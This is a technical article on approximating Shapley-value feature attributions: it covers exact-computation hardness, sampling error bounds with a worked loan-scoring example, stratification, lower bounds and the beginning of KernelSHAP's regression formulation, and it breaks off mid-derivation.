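# Approximation guarantees for Shapley explanations when exact computation is intractable

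## Shapley explanations and the kinds of error guarantee

A Shapley explanation takes one prediction of a machine-learning model and divides it among the model's input features. Each feature gets a number, positive if its value raised the output and negative if its value lowered it. The method comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share a group's winnings among its members. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used it as the basis for SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a framework for explaining predictions, and their software library made it one of the most popular ways to explain a model. For most models, though, the exact numbers take too long to compute, so users get estimates. There are several kinds of bound on the error of these estimates, and they are easy to confuse.

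### From coalitions to Shapley values

A Shapley explanation starts from a model with n features and one input whose prediction needs explaining. A coalition is a subset S of the features, and the model receives the actual values of only those features. The value function v assigns each coalition a number v(S), usually the model's output or expected output given only the features in S. So v(all) is the prediction itself, and v(none) is the model's output without any information about this input.

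Adding feature i to a coalition S changes the value by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). That change depends on which features are already there, so the Shapley value φ_i is a weighted average over every coalition S that lacks i:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The weight looks arbitrary until one reads it as a probability. Put the n features in a random order, all n! orders being equally likely, and hand them to the model one at a time. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features of S ahead of i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the rest behind it, so the weight is the chance that exactly the features in S come before i. The same number therefore has a second formula:

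φ_i = the average, over all n! orderings, of v(features before i, and i) − v(features before i)

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, used the ordering version to work out examples by hand. In one, a landlord who does no work shares a crop with landless peasants. A landlord who arrives in position k finds k − 1 peasants waiting and adds the whole crop they can raise, so the landlord's share is the average of those crops over all positions. Shapley had also proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing, interchangeable players get equal shares, the shares add up to the total, and a player's share in two games added together is the sum of that player's shares in each.

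Suppose a lender's model uses income, savings and debt to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay. The value function for one applicant is as follows.

| Coalition S | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.30 |
| income | 0.63 |
| savings | 0.62 |
| debt | 0.25 |
| income, savings | 0.83 |
| income, debt | 0.64 |
| savings, debt | 0.57 |
| all three | 0.84 |

Three features have six orderings. Each row below lists what every feature adds at the moment it arrives.

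| Ordering | Income | Savings | Debt | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income, savings, debt | +0.33 | +0.20 | +0.01 | 0.54 |
| income, debt, savings | +0.33 | +0.20 | +0.01 | 0.54 |
| savings, income, debt | +0.21 | +0.32 | +0.01 | 0.54 |
| savings, debt, income | +0.27 | +0.32 | −0.05 | 0.54 |
| debt, income, savings | +0.39 | +0.20 | −0.05 | 0.54 |
| debt, savings, income | +0.27 | +0.32 | −0.05 | 0.54 |
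| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+0.30** | **+0.26** | **−0.02** | **0.54** |

The subset formula gives the same result. For debt, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for income alone and savings alone, and 1/3 for the pair, so φ = (−0.05)/3 + 0.01/6 + (−0.05)/6 + 0.01/3 = −0.02. The three values sum to 0.54, which is v(all) − v(none) = 0.84 − 0.30.

Debt lowers the score when the model lacks the income figure and raises it slightly when the model has it. A debt that the income easily covers might count as a record of repayment. The two effects nearly cancel, and an estimate from a single random ordering has an even chance of having the wrong sign.

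### Filling in the missing features

Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the features outside S need substitute values, which are usually chosen in one of three ways. A fixed baseline takes them from a single reference input, such as all zeros or the average of the data. The marginal method, which many papers call interventional, draws them from the data without regard to the values in S and averages the model's output over the draws. The conditional method also averages over draws, but takes them from the distribution of the missing values among inputs that share the values in S. For example, if S contains only income and the applicant's income is high, the marginal method draws savings from applicants in general, while the conditional method draws savings from applicants with high incomes.

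The choice can change the explanation a good deal. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives a linear model in which, with an all-zeros baseline, a man's gender scores 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the model and the man are the same. The conditional method has a different fault, because it spreads credit over correlated features even when the model ignores some of them. It is also hard to carry out because the conditional distribution is usually unknown, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is a recent attempt to approximate it. The marginal and conditional methods agree when the features are independent (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*). "SHAP score" below means the Shapley value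 for the conditional choice, where v(S) is the model's expected output given the feature values in S.

Every guarantee in this field concerns the distance between an estimate and the Shapley value for the v the user chose, so it does not cover a bad choice of v.

### Why exact values are out of reach

The subset formula sums over coalitions, and n features have 2^n coalitions. Twenty features have about a million coalitions, and fifty have about 10^15. With the marginal or conditional method, each v(S) is an average over many model calls, where a model call is one evaluation of the model on one input.

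An exact algorithm that can only query values of v must query every coalition. Suppose it skips one coalition T. Raising v(T) by 1 would not change any of the values it received, but would increase the Shapley value of every feature in T by (|T| − 1)! (n − |T|)! / n!. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot be exact in both. However, this increase is often tiny. With 20 features and a coalition of 10, it is less than a millionth, so an algorithm that only needs to approximate the Shapley values can skip many coalitions.

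Reading the model's internals helps with some models and not with others, for a reason that takes only a few lines. In each row of the ordering table, the contributions are differences between consecutive values of v. When one adds them up everything cancels except the two ends, so every row sums to v(all) − v(none), and so does the average of the rows. Now take a classifier M that outputs 1 (accept) or 0 (reject) on n yes-or-no features, and let all 2^n inputs be equally likely. For an input e, v(all) is M(e). With no features given, the expected output v(none) is the fraction of all inputs that M accepts. Hence

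sum of the SHAP scores = M(e) − (number of accepted inputs) / 2^n

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) uses this identity to turn any exact SHAP algorithm into a counting algorithm. For example, the rule "(a and b) or c" accepts the input in which all three are true. The exact scores for that input are 2/24 for a, 2/24 for b and 5/24 for c, which sum to 3/8. This gives 8 × (1 − 3/8) = 5, which is how many of the eight possible inputs the rule accepts.

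#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions something has. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in #P, and computer scientists widely believe that no #P-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Counting the inputs that satisfy a logical formula is the standard example of a #P-complete problem, one that is both in #P and #P-hard. Exact SHAP scores are therefore #P-hard to compute for any type of classifier whose accepted inputs are #P-hard to count, including classifiers written as DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs of yes-or-no features.

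Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when features are independent, computing a model's SHAP scores is as hard as computing its expected output, up to polynomial factors. The new part of the proof shows how to compute SHAP scores from expected outputs. Suppose each feature joins a coalition independently with probability z/(1 + z), and the features left out are filled in at random. For yes-or-no features, this is the same as running the model on independent features with slightly shifted probabilities, so any method for computing expected outputs works here too. Multiplied by (1 + z)^n, this expected output is a polynomial in z, and its coefficient of z^k is the sum of v(S) over all coalitions of size k. Evaluating the polynomial at n + 1 different values of z gives enough linear equations to find all the coefficients. Doing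 this once with feature i fixed at "yes" and once at "no" yields φ_i.

Van den Broeck and colleagues used that equivalence to show that, when features are independent, SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and random forests that average their trees. Computing them is #P-hard for logistic regression, neural networks with sigmoid units and naive Bayes classifiers. The result for logistic regression is surprising because the model is so simple. If v instead conditions on the rows of an actual data set, computing exact scores is #P-hard even for a model that just returns one of its features.

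Other value functions sometimes change the complexity. Marzouk and colleagues found that for decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that output a number, the baseline and marginal versions take polynomial time on the rows of a data set, whereas the conditional version is NP-hard. For several kinds of neural network, and for tree ensembles that vote on a class, they proved that even the baseline version is hard. Under a fixed baseline, each v(S) takes one model call, so the difficulty comes from the number of coalitions, not from averaging over missing values.

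### Six kinds of guarantee

Most estimators use random sampling, so their guarantees allow some chance of failure. The failure probability δ is the largest chance, over the algorithm's own random draws, that the promised bound does not hold. Below, est_i is the estimate of φ_i, and each guarantee must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

- Additive error for one feature: |est_i − φ_i| ≤ ε for a feature i chosen in advance. The unit of ε is the unit of the model's output, here probability of repayment.
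- Simultaneous additive error: |est_i − φ_i| ≤ ε for all n features at once.
- Euclidean error of the whole vector: the square root of Σ (est_i − φ_i)² is at most ε.
- Relative error (also "multiplicative"): |est_i − φ_i| ≤ ε × |φ_i|, however small φ_i is.
- Correct sign: est_i is positive, negative or zero exactly when φ_i is.
- Correct order: est_i < est_j exactly when φ_i < φ_j.

The loan example shows how far these come apart. Here are its true values again, with three invented estimates.

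| Feature | True value | Estimate A | Estimate B | Estimate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Savings | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Debt | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.016 | −0.10 |

Set the additive tolerance at 0.05, the Euclidean tolerance at 0.07 and the relative tolerance at 25%.

| Guarantee | Estimate A | Estimate B | Estimate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, income only | met (0.04) | failed (0.06) | met (0.01) |
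| Additive, all features | met (worst 0.05) | failed (worst 0.06) | failed (worst 0.14) |
| Euclidean | failed (0.075) | met (0.067) | failed (0.16) |
| Relative, all features | failed (worst 250%) | met (worst 20%) | failed (worst 400%) |
| All signs | failed | met | met |
| Whole order | met | failed | met |

Estimate A is typical of a good sampler. Every value is within five percentage points of the truth, yet an applicant who read it would wrongly conclude that the debt had helped. Estimate B has small percentage errors throughout but still ranks savings above income, because their true values, 0.26 and 0.30, are close enough to swap order when each estimate can be off by up to 25%. Estimate C gets every sign and the whole order right but makes the debt look five times as harmful as it was.

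A relative error below 100% guarantees the right sign. It also guarantees an estimate of exactly zero when the true value is zero, so an algorithm with this guarantee could decide whether a feature's score is zero, which is a demanding requirement for a sampling algorithm. An additive error bound of ε guarantees the correct sign only when the true value's margin, its distance from zero, is more than ε. It guarantees the correct order of two features when their margin, the difference between their true values, is more than 2ε and the bound covers both.

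If the Euclidean error is at most ε, every feature is within ε of its true value. But if each of n features is within ε, the Euclidean error can be as large as √n × ε, which is 10ε for 100 features. Euclidean guarantees often measure the error relative to the length of the true vector, as in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024). A small relative error can then hide badly wrong values for small features. In the loan example, an estimate that was perfect except for giving debt +0.02 would have the wrong sign for debt, yet its Euclidean error would be only about a tenth of the vector's length.

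Guarantees for one feature and for all features differ partly in what the failure probability δ covers. With 100 features and a separate 5% failure probability for each, an explanation could contain as many as five values outside the error bound on average, and the user would not know which ones. A simultaneous guarantee with δ = 5% keeps the chance of any such value in the explanation to at most 5%.

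### What the hardness results assume

Sampling can approximate Shapley values to within an additive error for any model that one can query, but no efficient method can guarantee a relative error in general. The hardness results for relative error depend on assumptions about a few complexity classes.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One example is deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, where the assignment itself is the proof. RP and BPP are classes of yes-or-no problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve with a limited chance of error. A problem is in RP if some such algorithm returns "yes" with probability at least 3/4 when the true answer is yes, and never returns "yes" when it is no. BPP allows errors in both directions, each with probability at most 1/4. The 3/4 is a convention,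 since repeated runs can reduce the error. Twenty runs of an RP algorithm bring the chance of missing a "yes" below one in a trillion, and a majority vote over repeated runs similarly reduces the error for BPP.

Every problem in RP is also in NP. Hardly anyone believes that the two classes are equal, because equality would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, including satisfiability. A theorem that rules out an algorithm "unless NP = RP" shows that the algorithm can exist only if the two classes are equal.

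The standard goal for relative error is a fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme, or FPRAS. The user chooses any relative error ε, and the algorithm meets it with probability at least 3/4, in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. Some #P-hard problems have an FPRAS, including counting the inputs that a DNF formula accepts, for which Richard Karp and colleagues found one in 1989. Arenas and colleagues proved that computing the SHAP scores of DNF formulas has no FPRAS unless NP = RP, even though the identity above closely links those scores to that count.

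These theorems assume that the algorithm can read the model's full description, such as the clauses of a formula, the branches of a tree or the weights of a network. A black-box algorithm can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and its efficiency is measured by the number of model calls. An algorithm with the description can also run the model, so any black-box guarantee holds when the description is available. For the same reason, if no fast algorithm succeeds with the description, no fast black-box algorithm succeeds either, at least for models that are quick to run. Lower bounds for black-box algorithms can also be proved without any unproved assumption, as in the argument about the skipped coalition.

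The gap between the two kinds of access can be very large. A classifier over 50 yes-or-no features might accept exactly one input, the one that differs from the applicant's in every answer. If all inputs are equally likely, then by symmetry every feature has the same SHAP score, −2^(−50)/50, or about −2 × 10^(−17). Anyone who can read the rule can calculate this score immediately. But unless someone who can only query the classifier happens to try the one accepted input among about 10^15, they will see only rejections and be unable to tell it from a classifier that rejects everybody. If they then reported zero for every feature, the additive error would be negligible, about 2 × 10^(−17), but the relative error would be 100%.

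## Additive error from sampling feature orderings

A Shapley value is an average over feature orderings, so one can estimate it from a random sample of orderings. The sample size that guarantees a given additive error depends on no property of the model except the range of its output.

### The algorithm

Take first the case where each v(S) costs one model call, as it does with a fixed baseline.

1. Compute v(none) and v(all).
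2. Draw one of the n! orderings at random, each with the same probability.
3. Start with the empty coalition and add the features one at a time in that order, computing v after each addition.
4. For every feature, record how much v changed when it joined.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh draws until there are M orderings. The estimate for a feature is the average of its M recorded changes.

In the loan example, suppose the first draw is "savings, debt, income". The recorded changes are +0.32 for savings, −0.05 for debt and +0.27 for income. If the second draw is "debt, income, savings", the changes are −0.05 for debt, +0.39 for income and +0.20 for savings. The averages after two orderings are 0.33 for income, 0.26 for savings and −0.05 for debt, against true values of 0.30, 0.26 and −0.02. Both the averages and the true values sum to 0.54.

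Each ordering requires n − 1 new calls to v, since step 1 already evaluates the empty and full coalitions, and it gives one change in v for every feature. Another method is to draw a separate coalition for each feature and compute v with and without that feature. This makes the estimates for different features independent, which helps with some statistical tests, but it takes two calls per change instead of slightly less than one.

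Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in a 1960 RAND memorandum, *Values of Large Games, IV*, to measure the power of states in the US Electoral College. A state's Shapley value is the chance that it tips the vote when the states join a coalition in random order. Shapley (1961) applied Monte Carlo sampling to a horse market with 18 traders in *Values of Large Games, V*. Mann and Shapley (1962) then found a way to calculate the values of the 51-player Electoral College exactly in *Values of Large Games, VI*, and the exact values agreed with the sampled ones in showing that the system favours the larger states. Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues point out in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games* that the original study did not formally analyse its error.

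Castro, Gómez and Tejada developed the method for general cooperative games in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). Štrumbelj and Kononenko adapted it to machine learning by treating features as players and replacing missing features with randomly drawn values. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), Goldwasser and Hooker credit them with the basic SHAP estimator that samples each feature separately.

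### Proof of the error bound

Suppose the model's output always lies between 0 and 1. For a fixed feature i, let X_m be the change in output when i is added in the m-th ordering, so X_m lies between −1 and 1. The orderings are drawn independently and uniformly at random, so the X_m are independent and each has expected value φ_i. Hoeffding's 1963 theorem requires only these facts and the width of the interval containing X_m, which is 2 here.

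The proof works with D_m = X_m − φ_i, the error of a single ordering. For any s > 0, the sum of the D_m reaches Mε exactly when exp(s × sum) reaches exp(sMε). By Markov's inequality, a positive random quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t. Independence turns the mean of the exponential into a product, so

P(sum of D_m ≥ Mε) ≤ exp(−sMε) × (E[exp(sD)])^M

Hoeffding showed that a variable with mean zero, confined to an interval of width w, satisfies E[exp(sD)] ≤ exp(s²w²/8). With w = 2 this is exp(s²/2), and the right-hand side becomes exp(M(s²/2 − sε)). The best choice is s = ε, which gives exp(−Mε²/2). Underestimates obey the same bound, so

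P(|est_i − φ_i| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−Mε²/2)

The chance that at least one of n features misses is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2n exp(−Mε²/2). This step is the union bound. Setting the sum to at most δ and solving for M gives the simultaneous guarantee:

M ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

The changes of different features within one ordering depend on each other because they add up to a fixed total, but the union bound holds even when the failures are dependent. The same set of orderings can therefore be used to estimate the Shapley values of all the features, as *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) noted in proving bounds of this kind for general games. *Approximating power indices* (Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues, 2009) had earlier combined Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound for games whose only values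 are 0 and 1.

The argument holds for models of any size or architecture, even if the output jumps when an input changes slightly, and however the features interact. A logistic regression and a neural network with a trillion parameters need the same number of orderings, although each call to the network takes far more computation. Computing exact SHAP scores is #P-hard for both, but this does not affect the sampling guarantee. Database researchers use the same argument to measure how much each stored fact contributes to the answer to a query. In *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*, Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019) obtained an additive guarantee from a number of orderings proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε². *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) states that the only condition is that the query can be answered in polynomial time.

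The number of orderings needed grows with the square of the output's range. If the output runs from 0 to R instead of 0 to 1, every change lies between −R and R, and the bound requires R² times as many orderings, as in the version in *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026). A model that predicts house prices up to $1 million needs as many orderings for an error of $10,000 as a classifier needs for an error of 0.01. For an unbounded output, such as log-odds, Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the user clips the output or finds limits for it. If the output runs from 0 to 1 and adding a feature can never lower v, the changes also lie between 0 and 1, and a quarter as many orderings suffice.

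### What the guarantee costs

For 20 features, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 20,000 × ln(800), or about 134,000 orderings. At 19 model calls each, that is 2.5 million calls. Exact enumeration needs only 2^20, or 1.05 million. With 30 features, sampling takes about 4.1 million calls and enumeration takes 1.07 billion.

| Features | Orderings, ε = 0.01 | Calls, ε = 0.01 | Calls, ε = 0.05 | Calls for exact values |
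|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120,000 | 1.1 million | 43,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 134,000 | 2.5 million | 102,000 | 1.05 million |
| 30 | 142,000 | 4.1 million | 165,000 | 1.07 billion |
| 100 | 166,000 | 16 million | 657,000 | about 10^30 |
| 1,000 | 212,000 | 212 million | 8.5 million | about 10^301 |

If each v(S) takes one call, sampling at ε = 0.01 needs fewer calls than enumeration once there are at least 22 features. With fewer features, there is no reason to sample. Each added feature doubles the number of calls for enumeration, while the number for sampling grows slightly faster than n.

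The number of orderings needed depends mainly on the tolerance ε, and halving ε quadruples it. The failure probability δ matters less because it sits inside a logarithm. With 20 features, reducing δ by a factor of 1,000, from 5% to 0.005%, only about doubles the number of orderings.

Many users run far fewer orderings than the formula requires. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) score the sentences of a retrieved text by their Shapley values and drop the weakest ones before a language model reads it. They prove the same bound as above, with an extra term for the error of their learned value function. They then choose 50 orderings for texts of about 10 sentences, although they recommend higher counts. On a 0-to-1 scale with δ = 0.05, the sampling part of the bound is then ±0.49, which is too loose to provide almost any information about a Shapley value. The justification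 for using 50 orderings must therefore come from their experiments.

Hoeffding's bound covers the worst possible v, so sampling is ordinarily more accurate than the bound guarantees. Bachrach and colleagues tested it on simulated weighted voting games with 10 to 13 players, where they could also compute the exact values, running the sampler 10,000 times per game. They set the allowed failure probability at 2.5% or 5%, but in the sample results they report for Shapley values, at most 7 estimates in 100,000 missed the tolerance. About a quarter of the prescribed samples was enough to meet the targets. Much of this gap is due to low variance. In a game with 12 players, a player changes the outcome in about one ordering in 12, so its contributions are mostly zeros and their variance is about 0.08, compared with a maximum of 0.25 for a variable between 0 and 1.

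### One random completion per step

With the marginal and conditional methods, one random completion for each v(S) is enough to estimate the changes, without averaging over many.

For the marginal method, the procedure starts from a randomly chosen row of the data. Suppose the lender's model scores that row at 0.45. Replacing the row's income with our applicant's raises the score to 0.71 (+0.26). Replacing the savings then raises it to 0.88 (+0.17), and replacing the debt lowers it to 0.84 (−0.04), the applicant's own prediction. The procedure records these three changes and draws a new row for the next ordering.

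Each recorded change is the difference between two model outputs. Given the coalition S that came before feature i, these outputs have expected values v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S), so the expected change is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Averaging this over random orderings gives φ_i. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the change is still between −1 and 1, and fresh draws keep the orderings independent. The proof needed only these facts, so the same M guarantees the same ε. Each ordering now takes n calls instead of n − 1, because v(none) varies with the stranger.

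Averaging several random completions at each step would also waste model calls. Let A be the variance from the choice of coalition and B the variance from the random completion. With K completions per step, a recorded change has variance A + B/K. The number of calls that covers T orderings with one completion per step covers only T/K orderings with K completions per step, so the variance of the final estimate is (A + B/K) × K/T = (AK + B)/T. This is smallest at K = 1 for any model, so an additional call is more useful in a new ordering than in a second completion of an old one.

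For 20 features at ε = 0.01, using a single completion at each step instead of averaging over 100 reduces the number of calls from about 267 million to 2.7 million. Enumeration also requires more calls, since computing the exact marginal values over 100 reference rows takes 2^20 × 100, or about 105 million. Sampling with single completions already takes fewer calls than this enumeration at 15 features.

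The guarantee assumes that one can sample from the distribution that defines v. For the marginal method, drawing rows from the data is enough, but a program that reuses the same 100 stored rows estimates the Shapley values defined by those rows, not by the population they came from. For the conditional method, users usually have to sample from a fitted model of the data, and the guarantee then covers only the v defined by that model.

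### When the changes are small

In the loan example, the standard deviation of the changes is 0.03 for debt and about 0.06 for income and savings. Hoeffding's bound allows for a standard deviation as large as 1. If the changes hardly vary, far fewer orderings are enough, but guaranteeing the error with fewer orderings requires some way to establish that the variation is small.

If an upper limit σ² on the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives M ≥ σ²/(δε²) for a single feature, with no limit needed on the output. Maleki and colleagues also worked out this version. However, it has a factor of 1/δ where Hoeffding's bound has a logarithm, so M becomes large when δ is split over many features.

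The usual shortcut is to estimate the variance from the sample and treat the average as normally distributed. Castro, Gómez and Tejada based their 2009 error bound on the central limit theorem. Maleki and colleagues objected that the theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples, and that the error for a finite sample from an unknown distribution is unknown. The objection matters in practice, for example when a rule with 20 features outputs 1 only if all of them have their actual values. Each feature has a Shapley value of 0.05, since it changes the output only when it comes last in an ordering. With 30 sampled orderings, there is a 21% chance that a given feature never comes last. Its recorded changes and estimated variance are then zero, so the normal interval contains only 0, although the true value is 0.05.

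An empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance safely, by adding a term that covers rare large changes. In the form that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil proved in 2009, adapted here to changes between −1 and 1 and to n features at once, it reads

|est_i − φ_i| ≤ √(2 V_i L / M) + 14 L / (3(M − 1)), with L = ln(4n/δ)

where V_i is the sample variance of feature i's changes. The first term resembles a normal interval. The second does not depend on the variance, and it falls as 1/M, faster than the first. For the rule above, with 30 orderings, the second term alone exceeds 1, so the bound correctly promises nothing. The next table gives the number of orderings that brings the bound down to 0.01 for 20 features and δ = 0.05, when no feature's sample standard deviation exceeds the value shown.

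| Standard deviation of the changes | Orderings needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 154,000 |
| 0.3 | 19,600 |
| 0.1 | 6,600 |
| 0.05 | 4,800 |
| 0 | 3,400 |

Hoeffding's bound requires 134,000 orderings in every row, slightly fewer than the Bernstein bound in the worst case. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the Bernstein bound requires about one twentieth as many, which reduces the number of calls from 2.5 million to 125,000. At smaller standard deviations, its second term dominates and the number of orderings falls little further. Using single completions adds variance to the changes, so a model whose output depends heavily on the missing features will be higher in the table than its averaged v would suggest.

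The bound requires the user to fix M in advance. Checking it after every ordering and stopping once it looks good enough gives it many chances to fail. A simple remedy is to check only when M doubles and to divide δ equally among the checks. With ten checks, this adds ln(10), about 2.3, to L.

The variances of different features are also linked. If adding a feature never lowers v, the changes in one ordering are all nonnegative and sum to at most 1, so their squares also sum to at most 1. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) uses a concentration inequality that applies to the whole vector of estimates and depends on its total variance, so it needs no union bound. For such a v, applying this inequality to sampled orderings guarantees a Euclidean error of at most ε after (4/ε²) ln(2/δ) orderings. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 148,000 orderings, regardless of the number of features.

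### Stratifying by coalition size

In a random ordering, the number of features ahead of a given feature is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to n − 1. The Shapley value is therefore the plain average of n means, one per coalition size, each being the mean change in value from adding the feature to a coalition of that size. Ordinary sampling draws the sizes at random, so differences between these means add variance to the estimate. Stratified sampling removes that variance by fixing the number of draws for each size in advance.

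Sampling each coalition size separately can eliminate the error. Suppose v(S) is 1 when S has an odd number of features and 0 when it has an even number. With 20 features, adding a feature always changes v by +1 or −1, and every Shapley value is zero, which is nearly the worst case for ordinary sampling. But the change depends only on the size of the coalition, so one draw per size gives the exact answer.

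For most functions, the changes also vary within each size, and the best allocation makes the number of draws at each size proportional to the standard deviation there. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.2 at half the sizes and do not vary at the others, this allocation halves the variance of the estimate compared with equal numbers of draws. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) proves that stratified sampling with the best allocation never has a higher variance than sampling orderings. *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (Castro, Gómez and colleagues, 2017) reports gains in computational tests of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case.

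A 30% cut in variance reduces the number of draws by 30%, which is small next to the factor of 20 in the table above, and it may not reduce the number of calls at all. Stratifying separately for each feature gives up the shared orderings, so each change takes two calls instead of about one. The variance therefore has to fall by more than half before stratifying reduces the total number of calls. The estimator in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) avoids this problem by using each call to update the strata of many features. Its Hoeffding-type bound still scales slightly worse with n than the unstratified version's, because the worst case does not reflect how similar the changes within a stratum usually are.

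Stratification improves the worst-case bound when the range of the changes is known to vary with coalition size. Maleki and colleagues considered games in which v(S) lies between a|S| and b|S|, so that a player's changes at size k span an interval of width at most 2(b − a)(k + 1). Their derivation adds up the errors of the separate strata, and its last step omits a factor of √n. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all the draws together, with each stratum's share of the draws proportional to its interval width, gives practically the same result. The error then depends on the average width instead of the largest, which is about twice as big, so about a quarter of the draws suffice. A classifier's output usually has the same range at every coalition size, so this argument does not improve the bound there. A bound that uses the variance within the strata can still be tighter, and *A Survey on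 Data Markets* (2024) lists a method by Burgess and Chapman that applies an empirical Bernstein bound to stratified samples.

Adaptive schemes choose each coalition based on the results so far. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the written instructions that guide a language-model agent, where evaluating one coalition means running the agent on a set of tasks with some of the instruction steps left out. The method favours strata with high variance or few observations, and Liu and colleagues describe its estimates as biased when the budget is limited. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover such estimates, because the draws are neither independent nor centred on the Shapley value. Liu and colleagues instead check the method against exact values on instructions with few steps.

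### The limit on the 1/ε² rate

Better variance bounds shrink the constant in front of 1/ε², but they don't show whether a better algorithm could avoid the 1/ε² altogether. Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994) proved in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average* that the known sampling algorithms are optimal, up to a constant factor, for estimating the average of an arbitrary bounded function over a large domain. These algorithms use a number of queries proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε², as Goldreich explains in *A Sample of Samplers*.

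A short construction shows that the limit also applies to Shapley values. Fix a feature i and let v(S) = 0 for every coalition without it. For a coalition containing i and k other features, set v to 0 or 1 by a separate coin flip if k lies in the middle half of the possible sizes, and to 0 otherwise. The middle sizes carry half the weight in the Shapley value and contain an enormous number of coalitions, so the flips average out and φ_i is almost exactly half the coin's probability of heads. Let that probability be either 1/2 + 3ε or 1/2 − 3ε. The two possible Shapley values are then 3ε apart, so an estimate within ε is enough to tell which coin was used. Each query to v returns at most one flip, and telling the two coins apart takes a number of flips proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε². No algorithm that only queries v can do better for every v, as long as the number of coalitions is far larger than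 1/ε².

Deterministic algorithms do much worse. If a fixed rule picks the coalitions, v can be 0 on every coalition the rule picks and 1 on most of the others, and the algorithm will return the same answer as if v were 0 everywhere. Bachrach and colleagues proved that for the Banzhaf index, a relative of the Shapley value that weights all coalitions equally, a deterministic algorithm needs exponentially many queries even for an error that shrinks only as 1/√n.

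A quantum computer could avoid this limit because it can query many coalitions in superposition. Amplitude estimation needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε rather than 1/ε², which at ε = 0.01 means a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. *A Shapley Value Estimation Speedup for Efficient Explainable Quantum AI* (2024) develops an algorithm based on this technique, and *QGShap* (2025) applies it to explanations of graph neural networks. However, v has to run as a quantum circuit, so someone who can only send classical queries to a model can't use the speed-up.

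On ordinary hardware, the worst-case number of calls can be improved only in its dependence on n, the number of features. The lower bound does not grow with n, whereas sampling orderings takes about (2n/ε²) ln(2n/δ) calls. Much of this gap arises because a call in the middle of an ordering is used in only two estimates, one for the feature just added and one for the feature added next. Regression estimators reuse each call for all the features.

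## Guarantees for KernelSHAP and other regression estimators

KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator in Lundberg and Lee's SHAP library, draws a random sample of coalitions instead of adding features one at a time. It fits an additive function to the coalitions' values by least squares and reports the coefficients as estimates of the Shapley values. The method dates from 2017, but the first proof of its accuracy after a finite number of calls appeared in 2025.

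### Shapley values as the solution of a regression

Suppose each feature gets a fixed number x_i, and the predicted value of a coalition is v(none) plus the numbers of its members. If the features interact, no choice of numbers predicts every coalition correctly, but one can look for the best compromise by minimising

Σ_S w(s) × [ v(S) − v(none) − Σ_{i in S} x_i ]², with w(s) = 1 / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

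Here s is the number of features in S, C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size, and the sum runs over every coalition except the empty and the full one. The prediction must be exact for the full coalition, so the x_i must add up to v(all) − v(none), written Δ. The solution is the vector of Shapley values, a result Abraham Charnes and colleagues published in 1988.

In the loan example, n is 3, every weight is 1/6 and Δ is 0.54. Under the constraint, the value of each pair of features gives a target for the third. For instance, income and savings together raise the output by 0.53, which leaves 0.01 for debt. The six coalitions therefore give two targets for each feature, and the least-squares fit is their average.

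| Feature | Target from the feature alone | Target from the other two | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Savings | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Debt | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

To see why this works for any v, collect the terms of the subset formula by coalition. Each v(S) enters φ_i with a plus sign if i is in S and a minus sign if it is not, and the factorial weights are simple multiples of w(s):

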